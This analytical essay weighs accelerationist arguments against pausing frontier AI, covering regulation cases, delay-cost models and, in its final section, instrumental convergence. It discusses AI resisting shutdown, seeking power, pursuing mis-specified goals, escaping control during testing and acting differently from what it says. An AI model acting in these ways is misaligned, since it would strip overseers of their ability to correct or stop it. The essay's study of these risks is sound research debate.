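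A trial can make a useless drug look effective by chance, and regulators usually limit the probability of this to 2.5 percent. In a 2019 study, Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat calculated which limit would do the least total damage, given how deadly each disease is and what other treatments exist. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, the best limit was between 23.9 and 27.8 percent. For prostate cancer, which many men survive for decades, it was between 1.2 and 1.5 percent. By this calculation, the usual standard is far too strict for pancreatic cancer and too lax for prostate cancer, so neither loosening nor tightening it for all diseases would fix the problem.

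Defenders of drug regulation usually answer with thalidomide, a sedative that doctors in many countries gave to pregnant women for morning sickness. It caused severe limb defects in roughly 10,000 babies. The United States had only a handful of cases, mostly from samples that the manufacturer had given to doctors, because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), kept asking for better safety data. She was still asking when the German maker withdrew the drug in November 1961.

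Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Hooper and Henderson (2024) dispute the usual lesson drawn from thalidomide. They see no reason to think the FDA would never have approved the drug, and they cite two drug researchers who believe that even the 1962 rules would not have kept it off the market. Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters* repeats their conclusion that the 1962 law was a second and worse tragedy because it has kept good drugs from patients for six decades.

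They are right that a requirement to prove effectiveness does not directly address birth defects. But their argument does not count against the older requirement to show safety first, which gave Kelsey the power to refuse. The 1962 law also made that power more secure. Under the earlier law, an application took effect automatically after a set period unless the FDA objected, so Kelsey had to keep finding fault with it. The delay protected Americans because it gave doctors elsewhere time to discover what the drug did. A cautious country can learn from a less cautious one this way only if the harm stays with the people who took the risk.

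### Nuclear power

Andreessen's main example of excessive caution is nuclear power. He writes that bad ideas "effectively outlawed" fission, and Thierer told the R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview* that the United States had "precautionary-principled" it out of existence. Both exaggerate, since the country still has the world's largest fleet of reactors, which supply almost a fifth of its electricity. But it has built very few new ones since the 1980s.

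Andreessen also claims that the precautionary principle was invented to stop the large-scale use of civilian nuclear power, but the history does not support him. The term comes from the German *Vorsorgeprinzip*, which Aronson, in *When I use a word . . . . The Precautionary Principle*, traces to clean-air legislation of the 1960s and 1970s. The main German law of this kind dates from 15 March 1974. According to *Federal Immissions Control Act Event*, a record from the German environment agency (Umweltbundesamt), the law was meant to protect people, wildlife, soil, water and air from harmful environmental effects, and it became the basis for rules on air quality, noise and the safety of industrial plants.

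German nuclear law had required precautions against damage since 1959, but its first stated purpose was to promote nuclear energy, and West Germany built most of its reactors after the clean-air law passed. The dates fit the United States even less well. Aronson finds the precautionary principle in English-language documents only from 1982. By then American utilities had stopped ordering reactors, and they eventually cancelled every one they had ordered after 1973. Some opponents of nuclear power were already thinking in a precautionary way without using the phrase, and Andreessen could point to them, but that would be a different claim from his original one.

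In a 2020 paper, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues at MIT studied five decades of American nuclear construction, and their findings help show how much safety rules added to the cost. Later plants of the same design cost more than the first, even though experience should have made them cheaper. More than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs, such as engineering services and the supervision of workers, rather than from reactor hardware. The cost of containment buildings, the thick shells that keep radiation in after an accident, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explain only part of that increase. Workers on recent projects also got far less done per hour than the industry had expected.

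Regulation may have caused some of the soft costs too. When a regulator changes a requirement halfway through construction, engineers have to redesign parts of the plant while crews wait. Still, licensing was not the main source of delay at the two newest American reactors, at Vogtle in Georgia. They received their licence in 2012 and started commercial operation in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late and at more than twice the original budget. The contractor had begun with an unfinished design and went bankrupt during construction.

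Accelerationists have much stronger evidence from reactors that governments shut down. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan stopped all its reactors and burned more imported fossil fuel, which raised the price of electricity. Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi found that people used less heating and that more of them died in very cold weather. In a 2019 working paper, they estimated about 1,280 such deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 large cities, which had a little over a quarter of Japan's population. By comparison, they cite 1,232 deaths from the evacuation around the plant and a projection of 130 eventual deaths from radiation.

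Germany closed almost half of its reactors within months of the same accident. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha compared what followed with a model of the electricity system in which those reactors stayed open. Coal and imports replaced most of the lost power. They first estimated about 1,100 additional deaths a year from air pollution, and in their published paper they put the total cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, most of it from such deaths.

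These governments made the mistake Sunstein calls system neglect. They examined the risk of reactors closely but paid much less attention to the risk of what would replace them. The estimates depend on models, but coal smoke kills so many more people than nuclear power that moderate errors would not change the result. The lesson applies best where people know both risks fairly well. By 2011 engineers had decades of records on reactors and coal plants, including the worst accidents, but no such records exist for superintelligence.

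### Data protection, French firms and Europe's lag

Software is an example closer to AI. In May 2018 the European Union began enforcing the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which limits what companies may do with personal data. Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They estimate that the law drove out about a third of available apps and halved the rate at which new ones appeared. Using a model of the market, they estimate that users would in the long run lose about a third of the value they got from apps.

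Most of the apps that disappeared had few users, and most of the estimated loss comes from apps that developers never released. Nobody can tell in advance which app will succeed, so halving the number of attempts also removes some future successes. The estimate covers the law's harms but not what people gained in privacy. Since almost any app could have European users, the study also lacked a group of clearly unaffected apps for comparison.

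Rules that have nothing to do with technology can also discourage innovation. In France, many labour laws start to apply when a company reaches 50 employees. Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen found that companies just below this size are noticeably less likely to innovate, because growth would bring new obligations. These companies also increase innovation less than others do when demand for their products rises. The researchers estimate that the laws reduce innovation across the economy by 5 to 6 percent. The laws mostly discourage small improvements and have much less effect on radical inventions. The loss is real, but it is far too small to explain why Europe has no company the size of Google.

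The legal scholar Anu Bradford argues that Europe's lag has other causes. Google, Amazon and Facebook were well ahead before the GDPR took effect. Bradford blames a market divided by national laws and languages, a shortage of investors willing to fund risky companies, bankruptcy laws that punish failure harshly, and a poor record of attracting skilled immigrants. A start-up in California can sell to the whole United States and raise money nearby, while one in Portugal needs lawyers in several countries to sell and raise money across Europe.

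Bradford's list is a good reply to the narrow version of premise 3, because repealing Europe's digital rules would not create a venture capital industry. It is a weaker reply to the wide version, because bankruptcy law, immigration policy and 27 sets of company law are all government rules, and somebody who wants more technology has reason to change them. But in several cases the remedy is to replace many national rules with a common European one, which is an odd fit for a movement that opposes central authority.

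### What held AI back in 2025 and 2026

Frontier developers in the United States did not need a licence to train a model in 2025 or 2026. Thierer told the R Street Institute that 820 AI bills were pending in the country and called proposals to limit computing power a "war on computation". Most bills never become law, though companies may spend money preparing for them. (A few states have passed laws on frontier models, mainly about safety plans and reporting.)

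Rules cost more in Europe, where the European Commission estimated that its AI Act would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the price of a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, plus up to €7,500 for outside checks. A company without a quality-control system might have to spend between €193,000 and €330,000 to set one up. A frontier laboratory could easily afford that, but a start-up with €1 million in the bank might give up. This supports Thierer's complaint that large companies can use regulation to keep out competitors, and is a reason to write rules that apply only above a certain size.

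Europeans have also waited for products. Meta launched its AI assistant in the United States in September 2023 but brought it to the European Union only in March 2025, after a dispute with regulators over the use of people's posts as training data. For users who wanted it, regulation was the main obstacle for much of that time.

China is a useful test because since 2023 it has required companies to register public generative AI services with the authorities and pass a security assessment. These requirements did not stop Chinese companies from releasing some of the world's best open-weight models, and more than 300 services had registered by the spring of 2025. The companies complained far more about an American rule, the export controls that keep the best chips out of China. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, and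 that money had never been a problem. Premise 3 fits his case well, but few American accelerationists who want to win a race with China would cite it.

Elsewhere, the companies building the largest models mostly ran short of physical things, including memory. An AI chip can only calculate as fast as memory supplies it with the model's weights, so each chip needs a large amount of high-bandwidth memory. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply nearly all of it. In October 2025 SK Hynix said it had already sold its entire output for 2026. In December Micron's chief executive said the company could meet only half to two thirds of the demand from several important customers. The research firm TrendForce forecast that contract prices for ordinary memory would rise by 55 to 60 percent in the first quarter of 2026, as factories switched to the kind AI needs. New factories take years to build, and relaxing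 AI rules would not speed up their construction.

Electricity was also in short supply. In November 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that his biggest problem was no longer a lack of chips, and that he might have chips in storage that he could not plug in. The International Energy Agency had warned in April that connection problems could delay about a fifth of the data centres planned around the world by 2030. A new transmission line takes four to eight years in rich countries. In the United States, a typical power plant that opened in 2023 had applied to join the grid almost five years earlier.

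The wide version of premise 3 is most convincing here. Part of the wait is for transformers and turbines, which manufacturers can't supply fast enough, but much of it is for permits, studies and court cases. Governments could shorten these without changing any AI safety rules, and many pause advocates would not object to faster grid expansion in itself.

Some of these rules still protect people. Elon Musk's company xAI avoided the wait for grid power at its Memphis data centre by bringing in gas turbines, which added to the air pollution nearby. Environmental lawyers counted as many as 35 on the site, and the company was running turbines without an air permit. In July 2025 the county gave it a permit for 15, despite protests from neighbours who already had some of the worst air in the region.

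Once a model exists, its users determine how quickly it is adopted. In McKinsey's survey, the organisations that gained most tended to be those that had redesigned their work. Rules slow this redesign in hospitals and banks, where a mistake can hurt people. In most offices, a manager can legally reorganise a department around AI, and the obstacle is the amount of work it takes.

Regulation therefore looks like the main obstacle for some products, such as medicines everywhere and chatbots in Europe. It does not look like the main obstacle to building more capable models in the United States, the work that pause advocates want to slow. But if AI rules have cost little so far, this is partly because they have required little. A serious pause would cost far more, because it is meant to be the main obstacle to that work.

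### When a mistake can't be reversed

The drugs and reactors in the cases of excessive caution can do terrible harm, and withdrawing thalidomide did not heal the children it had injured. But society survived each mistake, found out what had happened and could stop it from happening again. Thierer's case for trial and error relies on this ability to recover and learn. He credits the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who argued that people become safer by trying things, failing and learning.

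An example shows how much depends on being able to stop using an invention that proves harmful. Suppose an invention has an 80 percent chance of bringing 2 units of benefit a year for 50 years, and a 20 percent chance of instead doing 10 units of harm a year. People can release it now and learn after one year which kind it is, or they can test it for five years first and be sure. The table gives the average result.

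| | Release now | Test first |
|---|---|---|
| People can stop the harm once they discover it | +78 | +72 |
| The harm continues for all 50 years | −20 | +72 |

In the first row, testing means losing five years of benefits and prevents only one year of harm, so Thierer's rule is better. In the second, the probabilities and the yearly harm are the same, but releasing the invention is a serious mistake. We can infer little about products in the second row from evidence that regulators have been too cautious with products in the first.

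Some AI failures can be corrected after release, but others may not be. If a chatbot flatters its users, its developer can correct the fault within days. But nobody can recall a model whose weights are already on thousands of computers, and if an AI escaped human control and could resist attempts to shut it down, there might be no chance to try again.

Thierer allows for this in principle. In the R Street interview he accepted some form of precaution where harm is "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, and catastrophic". But he requires all of these conditions together, so a 5 percent chance of human extinction would not qualify, because it is not highly probable. Almost nobody would board a plane with a 5 percent chance of crashing. Sunstein, a critic of strong precaution, thinks that even a 1 in 100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths deserves very serious attention. In the inequality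 for the two errors, too, the acceptable probability shrinks as H grows, so "highly probable" is the wrong standard for the largest harms.

Copying the FDA would not solve the problem either. *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Carpenter, 2024) gives several reasons to doubt that a simple version of drug-style approval would suit frontier AI. Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, defines approval regulation as a licence that depends at least partly on experiments the developer must run. A drug is a fixed substance that researchers can give to a few volunteers before anyone else takes it, but a developer can update an AI model every week, and customers can combine it with tools that did not exist when it was tested. A drug on a laboratory shelf is also harmless, whereas a sufficiently capable model could do damage during testing.

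The example above assumed a test that reveals the truth in five years, but no one has a test for whether a superintelligence would stay under human control. If a government required proof anyway, it would in effect ban superintelligence until someone invented the test, as the 2025 statement on superintelligence asks. Under permissionless innovation, development would continue until opponents could prove serious harm, and they don't have a test either.

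Sunstein suggests matching the response to the strength of the evidence: more research when it is weak, public disclosure when it is stronger, and controls when it is stronger still. This approach would suit most uses of AI. It works less well for a catastrophe that isn't preceded by smaller accidents, because the evidence that would justify controls might arrive too late to use.

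## What delay costs in lives

Accelerationists argue that waiting for better evidence also leads to deaths (premise 4). In his manifesto, Andreessen writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and he calls the deaths that a blocked AI would have prevented "a form of murder". In *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, published the next day, Meyer (2023) objected that AI could also end lives. He also asked whether anyone seriously wants to slow AI in science and medicine. Few people do, but a pause on training frontier models could still slow medical research that would have used them.

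Andreessen claims both that delay leads to deaths and that the people who cause the delay are to blame for those deaths, much as a murderer would be. The first claim is arithmetic, and it could be right even if the second, moral claim is wrong.

### The charge of murder

Murder normally means killing someone on purpose, and most people think killing is worse than failing to save. The philosopher James Rachels questioned that second view in 1975 with a story about two men who each stand to inherit money if a young cousin dies. One drowns the boy in the bath. The other goes in planning to do the same, sees him slip and hit his head, and watches him drown. Rachels thought the second man was no better than the first. Unlike these men, who both want the boy dead, pause advocates don't want anyone to die of cancer.

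Andreessen could reply that a ban is more than a failure to help, since holding back a rescuer while a child drowns is worse than standing by. That is a good point, but suppose the rescuer was about to drive a speedboat through a crowd of swimmers. Nobody would call the person who stopped him a murderer, even if she misjudged the danger. Whether she was right to stop him depends on how many people each choice put at risk, so judging a ban still requires comparing the lives at risk with and without it.

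Andreessen's charge of murder would also cover more people than he intends. If every preventable death is a form of murder, an investor who funds a photo app instead of a malaria drug is guilty too. On the usual view, causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one, so a developer whose AI kills people is more to blame than someone who delayed a cure.

His claim corrects a common bias. The economist Thomas Schelling observed in 1968 that people will give generously to save one named child but care much less about a small drop in the death rate that would save more. The victims of delay are statistical in this sense, since nobody can say which patients a future drug would have cured, but their deaths matter just as much. The people saved by a lower risk of catastrophe are statistical too, so anyone who counts the victims of delay has to count them as well. Cutting the chance of extinction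 by 0.1 percentage points saves about 8 million people on average, though nobody could ever name one of them.

### What one year costs

About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent 10 percent of those deaths, a year's delay costs 6 million lives. Extinction would kill all 8.2 billion people alive. In terms of the earlier inequality, Δp × L > C, the delay breaks even when

Δp = 6 million / 8.2 billion ≈ 0.07 percentage points

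So a year's delay would be worth it if it lowered the risk of extinction from 5 percent to 4.9 percent.

The 10 percent is an assumption, and the estimate changes in proportion to it. The calculation still holds if hospitals adopt the improvements gradually. If the benefits build up over 20 years and a delay pushes the whole process back by one year, the total loss is still the number of deaths that would be prevented in one year at the final rate. But a year's delay in training a model may postpone a cure by much less than a year if clinical trials or factories are the bottleneck.

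Counting years of life instead of lives makes the loss from delay look smaller, because most people who die are old. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) puts the average remaining life of people alive today at about 40 years in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. If each prevented death adds 10 years, the break-even point falls to a quarter of its previous value.

If future generations count, an even smaller fall in extinction risk would justify one year's delay, since extinction would also prevent every later birth. About 130 million babies are born each year, so a thousand years at that rate would add 130 billion people to the loss. The table gives the required fall in percentage points.

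| What the calculation counts | AI prevents 1% of deaths | AI prevents 10% | AI prevents 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives of people alive now | 0.007 | 0.07 | 0.37 |
| Their remaining years of life | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Lives, including the next 1,000 years of births | 0.0004 | 0.004 | 0.02 |

Many accelerationists hope for much more, such as a cure for ageing that would let people live for centuries. This would not make delay much harder to justify. Each person who died during a one-year delay would lose centuries of life, but extinction would take the same centuries from everyone else, who would otherwise have received the cure a year later. Even if AI prevented all 60 million deaths, the delay would only need to lower the risk of extinction by about 0.7 percentage points to break even. Long lives make a large difference only if the alternative to AI now is no AI at all.

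Whether someone can justify a delay on these numbers also depends on how likely they think extinction is. If they put the risk at 0.01 percent, a year's delay can't meet the 0.07 point threshold, because even eliminating the risk would lower it by only 0.01 points. But someone who puts the risk at 10 percent, and thinks a year of safety work would remove a tenth of it, expects the delay to save 82 million lives and lose 6 million.

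### Ten million years for one percentage point

Two decades earlier, *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) had already opened with what looks like the strongest accelerationist argument anyone has made. The group of galaxies around ours contains roughly 10¹³ stars. If each could support 10¹⁰ people, every second's delay in settling them would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. If computers could simulate minds, the loss would be about 10²⁹ potential lives a second.

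Bostrom then uses these numbers to argue that someone who wants to maximise total well-being should put safety first and hardly worry about speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay people could realistically cause would last years or decades. If a civilisation would flourish for a billion years, a delay of 10 million years would take away only 1 percent of that time. A one-percentage-point cut in the risk of losing the whole future is therefore worth about as much as avoiding that delay.

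The argument assumes that future lives count as much as present ones and that more good lives make the world better. Someone can reject either assumption. Supporters of e/acc can less easily reject the conclusion, because they want civilisation to spread across the galaxy, and by that standard a small risk of never getting there outweighs a long delay. They could reply that AI successors would settle the galaxy instead. Bostrom defined an existential catastrophe as the loss of intelligent life that began on Earth, or of its potential, so the replacement of humans by a flourishing AI civilisation might not count as one. This reply doesn't address the deaths of 8.2 billion people, and it works only if the successors have lives worth living, which Jezos and bayeslord assume without evidence.

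Bostrom reached a different conclusion for people who hold a person-affecting view, on which only the interests of people who exist, or will exist anyway, matter. They can't treat a delay of even a few decades as trivial, because most of the people they care about could die of old age before it ended. Bostrom wrote that they would have to weigh that risk against the risk of everyone dying in a catastrophe.

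### Now or never

In his 2026 paper, Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to a dangerous operation for a heart patient who will die fairly soon without it. He objects to the comparison with Russian roulette because nobody needs to play it. About 170,000 people die every day, so going without superintelligence is not safe either.

His simplest model offers two choices, launching superintelligence immediately or never building it. Without it, the average person has 40 years left. With it, he assumes that medicine would keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. At that rate people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching gives a longer life expectancy when

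(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below 97 percent. Even if superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

The 97 percent figure depends heavily on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as a year now. Bostrom also considers a discount rate of 3 percent a year. In the same two-way choice, the limit then falls to about 44 percent, or rises to about 72 percent if life after superintelligence is twice as good as life now. Many people would refuse a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them, and Bostrom allows for this in later versions by making additional years gradually less valuable.

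The 97 percent figure applies to a choice between superintelligence today and none ever. An accelerationist could quote it to argue that almost any risk is acceptable, but hardly any proposals for a pause offer that choice. Even the prohibition that the 2025 statement calls for need not be permanent.

### Now or later

Bostrom's next model allows a launch at any time. The risk starts at p and falls as safety research continues, at a rate r. Meanwhile people keep dying at a rate m₀, which he sets at 1/40, or 2.5 percent a year. After a successful launch the death rate falls to m₁, or 1/1,400. Waiting a little longer saves people from a failed launch but lets others die before any launch happens. His formula for the best launch date implies that people should launch at once only if

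p < (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

If safety research achieves nothing, r is zero and the limit is again 97 percent. The limit falls quickly once waiting makes AI safer. The table combines this limit with the waiting times from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Yearly fall in AI risk | Launch at once if risk is below | Best wait if risk is 20% | If risk is 50% | If risk is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
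| None | 97% | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The longest waits are generally justified when research reduces the risk at a slow or moderate pace. If it reduces the risk very quickly, the work is soon done, and if it hardly reduces the risk, there is little reason to wait.

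Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 50 percent today and falls by a tenth each year. Life expectancy is 40 years if nobody ever builds superintelligence and 700 years if someone launches it today. Waiting 9.4 years raises life expectancy to about 910 years because the risk falls to 19 percent, even though about a fifth of the people alive now will have died by then. Someone who compared only launching now with never launching would launch today and lose more than 200 years of life expectancy.

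The strongest accelerationist argument from the model is that a pause might never end. Bostrom lists this among his worries, since each new generation of officials might find its own reasons to wait. In the example, waiting is better than launching today unless the pause has more than about a 24 percent chance of becoming permanent. That is a high threshold, but a worldwide ban enforced by a powerful agency could conceivably exceed it.

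Bostrom's death rate overstates how many people would die during a short delay. A constant rate of 2.5 percent gives the right average lifespan, but it implies about 205 million deaths in the first year, when the real number is about 60 million. The real rate is 0.73 percent, because most people alive are young or middle-aged and will die decades from now. Putting that rate into the condition above, with risk falling by a tenth a year, lowers the limit for an immediate launch from 19 percent to about 6 percent. Bostrom's rate is more reasonable for long delays, because the people alive today will grow old during them.

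The average also hides a conflict between the old and the young. By the same condition, an 85-year-old with a 10 percent chance of dying this year should want an immediate launch at any risk up to about 48 percent. A healthy ten-year-old in a rich country is less likely to die this year than Bostrom expects people to be after superintelligence, so the child should want to wait as long as the risk is falling at all. Bostrom thinks people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, and that giving more weight to the worst-off would shorten the best delay. He adds that grandparents and grandchildren may each prefer the timing that is better for the other.

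The comparison with surgery fails here because a heart patient decides for himself whether to have the operation, while a launch would impose the risk on everyone, including people who are healthy and people who have said no.

In later versions of the model, Bostrom assumes that safety research speeds up once researchers can study the finished system, with weeks or months of very rapid progress, about a year of fast progress, and then diminishing returns. The best policy is then often to move quickly until AGI exists and pause for months or a few years before deploying it, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also allows for safety tests, so that people can launch early if a system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing.

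This differs considerably from Andreessen's position because it includes a deliberate pause when a company would be most eager to sell its product. It also depends on the burst of progress, because there would be less reason to hurry towards the dangerous system if researchers could learn most of what they need from weaker ones. And an AI that could escape during testing would be dangerous before anyone deployed it.

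In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerationism, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he is 65, so he objects on his own behalf as well as that of future generations. But Bostrom writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and he leaves the interests of future generations for later work.

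Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) reaches a broadly similar conclusion with a simpler model. It weighs the risk of launching AGI against the other dangers humanity faces while it waits, and finds that humanity could rationally accept a launch risk of a few percent. Selfish people who want to survive should accept even more, which Binder finds worrying. They will die of something else if superintelligence does not save them, and they don't count the future generations that a catastrophe would prevent.

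### How much risk higher incomes are worth

Andreessen promises abundance as well as longer lives, and C leaves out the abundance if it counts only lives. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Jones (2023) asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in exchange for higher incomes. In his simplest model, AI makes the economy grow by 10 percent a year but brings a 1 percent chance of extinction for each year people use it. Jones says he made up the risk figure, and he chose the fast growth to give AI the benefit of the doubt.

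He values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times what the average person consumes in a year. At first, then, the 1 percent risk from another year of AI is equivalent to losing 6 percent of a year's consumption. That is less than the 10 percent growth AI brings, so people should go ahead. But as they get richer, a year of life becomes worth more compared with further growth, and they should stop when it is worth ten times their yearly consumption.

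How soon that happens depends on γ, the number economists use to measure how quickly additional income loses its value as people get richer. When γ is 1, each doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being, and when γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before.

| γ | Years of using AI | Consumption rises to | Risk of extinction accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's level | 33% |
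| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

If the risk is 2 percent a year instead of 1, the cost in the first year is 12 percent and the benefit is still 10. People should then stop at once, for every value of γ in the table. So raising a made-up number by one percentage point changes the answer from 40 years of rapid growth to none.

When γ is 2 in Jones's model, even infinite wealth would raise well-being only a sixth above the present American level, so Americans should accept at most a 1 in 7 chance of extinction to get it. People in poor countries gain more from additional income, so they could reasonably accept more risk. By this reasoning, accelerationists in Silicon Valley would gain the least from abundance, because most of them are already rich.

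Jones makes an exception for AI that reduces deaths. Extra years of life don't lose their value as quickly as extra consumption, so people can accept a much larger risk of extinction in exchange for them. In his model, as in Bostrom's, medicine is therefore the best reason to take risks with AI, and cheap goods are a much weaker one, at least in countries that already have plenty.

In the simple model, people cannot wait for AI to become safer. Houlden added pauses to it in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (2024). In August 2025 he reported an error in the code that calculated the best pause. The code had found a pause that was better than similar ones but not necessarily the best overall. The corrected code gives pauses longer than zero in some cases.

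### Waiting in order to learn

People may also delay because they don't yet know how dangerous a technology is. *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, by Acemoglu and the economist Todd Lensman, models a society that learns over time whether a new technology will cause a disaster. If it does, some industries can't easily stop using it. According to Jones, the model can justify delaying the adoption of AI when its harms are partly irreversible. In the model, the best policy is to adopt slowly at first, then faster as time passes without a disaster and one seems less likely.

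Acemoglu and Lensman also find that faster growth can be a reason for slower adoption, because a more productive technology may do proportionally more damage if something goes wrong. This is a useful reply to the argument that AI's large benefits are enough to justify adopting it quickly. But the model concerns misuse that society can learn about gradually, and a few years without serious harm would be weaker evidence of safety for an AI that behaves well only while people can still correct it.

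Matt Clancy asks a similar question about science as a whole in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). Science makes people healthier and richer, but it may also help someone engineer a pandemic. Clancy takes his estimates of the danger from a forecasting tournament of subject experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction. If he leaves out the possibility that science ends civilisation, its returns are strongly positive, even after subtracting the damage from more frequent pandemics. If he includes it, the answer depends on how much he values the distant future and whose forecasts he uses, because the two groups disagreed widely about the risk. In his model, therefore, only the small chance of an irreversible disaster could justify a general slowdown of science.

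Whether a delay is worthwhile also depends on what it achieves. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a laboratory that divides its computing power among customers, research on more capable models and safety research. The model starts from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, 18 months of development bring a 75 percent chance that people permanently lose control of AI. Under one rule, the laboratory first puts all its computing power into safety and then develops AI along the original path, at most a year late. If safety research is just productive enough for this rule to work as intended, the risk falls to 8 percent. Customers lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years, and everything they would have received in the first two years.

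If losing control killed everyone, that fall in risk would save about 5.5 billion lives on average. Even if the scenario overstates the fall by a factor of 900, the true fall would still roughly meet the 0.07 point threshold that justifies a year's delay. But the scenario's numbers are judgements, and nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. If it provides none, the laboratory delays the benefits without becoming any safer. Gan also points out that pausing development does not remove the danger from models already running, because the risk of having a model is separate from the risk of building a stronger one.

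### Counting only what people can predict

The best accelerationist reply to *Astronomical Waste* is that nobody can predict what a policy will do over millions of years. Housing economists have decades of data and still disagree about what a law will do in twenty years. No government would start a terrible war because someone had calculated that it would benefit people in a billion years. On this view, AI policy should likewise weigh the effects people can foresee, such as cures for patients who are ill now. A delay might also have no effect on the distant future if AI eventually takes over anyway.

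This is a good reason to distrust calculations in which 10²³ future people outweigh everything else. But extinction in the next few decades would still matter as a near-term effect, because it would kill everyone alive. The 0.07 point threshold counts no future people. A careful accelerationist can accept this and still reject most pauses. She might agree to one year's delay for a ten-point fall in the risk of extinction, which would save 820 million lives on average, but refuse ten years' delay for a one-point fall, which would save 82 million. Her refusal makes sense if AI would prevent nearly all deaths, since 600 million people would then die because of the delay. If AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths, that number falls to 60 million and she should accept the delay.

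The comparison with housing policy is also weaker than it looks. The effects of a housing law fade or get mixed up with thousands of other changes, but extinction can't be reversed, and we can predict that no people will live after it. Governments sometimes plan for the distant future when a harm lasts long enough, as the United States did when it set radiation limits a million years ahead for a proposed nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. Still, accelerationists can fairly say that most voters and governments give distant generations very little weight, and that a policy nobody would accept in other areas needs a special defence.

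The rule against speculation has to apply to the benefits of AI as well. Nobody has observed a superintelligence curing ageing or killing everyone. Both predictions assume a machine far more capable than any that exists, and an AI able to redesign human biology could presumably do great harm with the same knowledge. Anyone who ignores the catastrophe because it is speculative should also ignore the 1,400-year lives, which leaves better screening, faster drug discovery and safer cars. These save fewer lives and often depend more on deployment than on training a stronger model. A calculation that includes the 1,400-year lives has to include a probability of catastrophe too.

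## Whether warnings of catastrophe should be believed

Comparing the lives lost to delay with the lives at risk requires an estimate of the probability of catastrophe. Accelerationists think this probability is too low to justify a pause (premise 5). Andreessen's main reason is that AI is not alive, so it has no goals and can't decide to kill anyone.

### Whether a machine without desires can do harm

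A chess program finds the moves that defeat its opponent without having desires, and a heat-seeking missile follows an aircraft without hating it. To judge whether a system is dangerous, people need to know what its actions tend to cause and whether it stops when they tell it to, and they can study both without deciding whether it is alive.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry makes a more careful argument in Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t*. He disputes instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI with almost any goal has reason to avoid shutdown, gather resources and stop people from changing its goals, because these help it succeed. Boudry thinks this describes creatures that evolved, since they had to survive to reproduce. A chess program doesn't resist when someone closes it one move before checkmate. Developers can also design an AI to pursue its goals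 only until someone tells it otherwise, and can set its reward to zero if it resists shutdown.

This is a good reason to doubt that a survival instinct comes automatically with intelligence. But developers train a language model on scores rather than writing its goals line by line, and a penalty for resisting shutdown discourages only the resistance that the scoring detects. In a later comment on his site, Boudry takes seriously the danger that AI will imitate human self-preservation because it learned from human writing. He would support hard limits on agents that work on their own for long periods without proper safeguards, which is more restraint than Andreessen's argument allows.

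In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) accepts that power would help an AI achieve many goals but denies that the AI must therefore seek it. Money would help Thorstad too, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An agent that seeks some power also need not seek enough to disempower humanity. Most people want a salary, but few rob banks and very few want to rule the world. Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that most goals would lead an agent to keep its options open, and so to tend to seek power. Thorstad argues that their theorems don't establish that an AI would seek enough power to disempower humanity.

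Thorstad agrees that AI systems often learn the wrong goal. Researchers rewarded one agent for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, and it put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys, then began collecting keys and ignoring the chests. But these were simple systems, and a slightly wrong goal need not lead to catastrophe. An AI that cared a little too much about green tea would be misaligned but not catastrophic. Thorstad doubts that a system with a broad understanding of morality would go wrong badly enough to sacrifice humanity. He told OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

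Thorstad's objections are strong against anyone who treats catastrophe as proven, but they don't show that it is very unlikely, because an unproven conclusion can still be true. His test of GPT-4o measures only what the model writes about an imaginary case. A month after his paper appeared, a real case showed how much a model's actions can differ from what it writes.

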